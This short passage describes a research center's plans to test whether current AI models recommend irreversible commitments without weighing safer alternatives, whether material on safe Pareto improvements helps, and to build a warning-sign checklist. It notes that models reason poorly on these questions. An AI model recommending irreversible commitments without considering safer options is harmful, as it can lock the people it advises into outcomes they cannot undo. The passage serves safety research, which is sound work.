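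The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether giving them material about safe Pareto improvements helps. It also wants to develop a checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems. Its researchers hope to delegate some of the remaining theoretical questions to AI assistants, but in their experience, current models reason poorly about these improvements even when given a lot of background.
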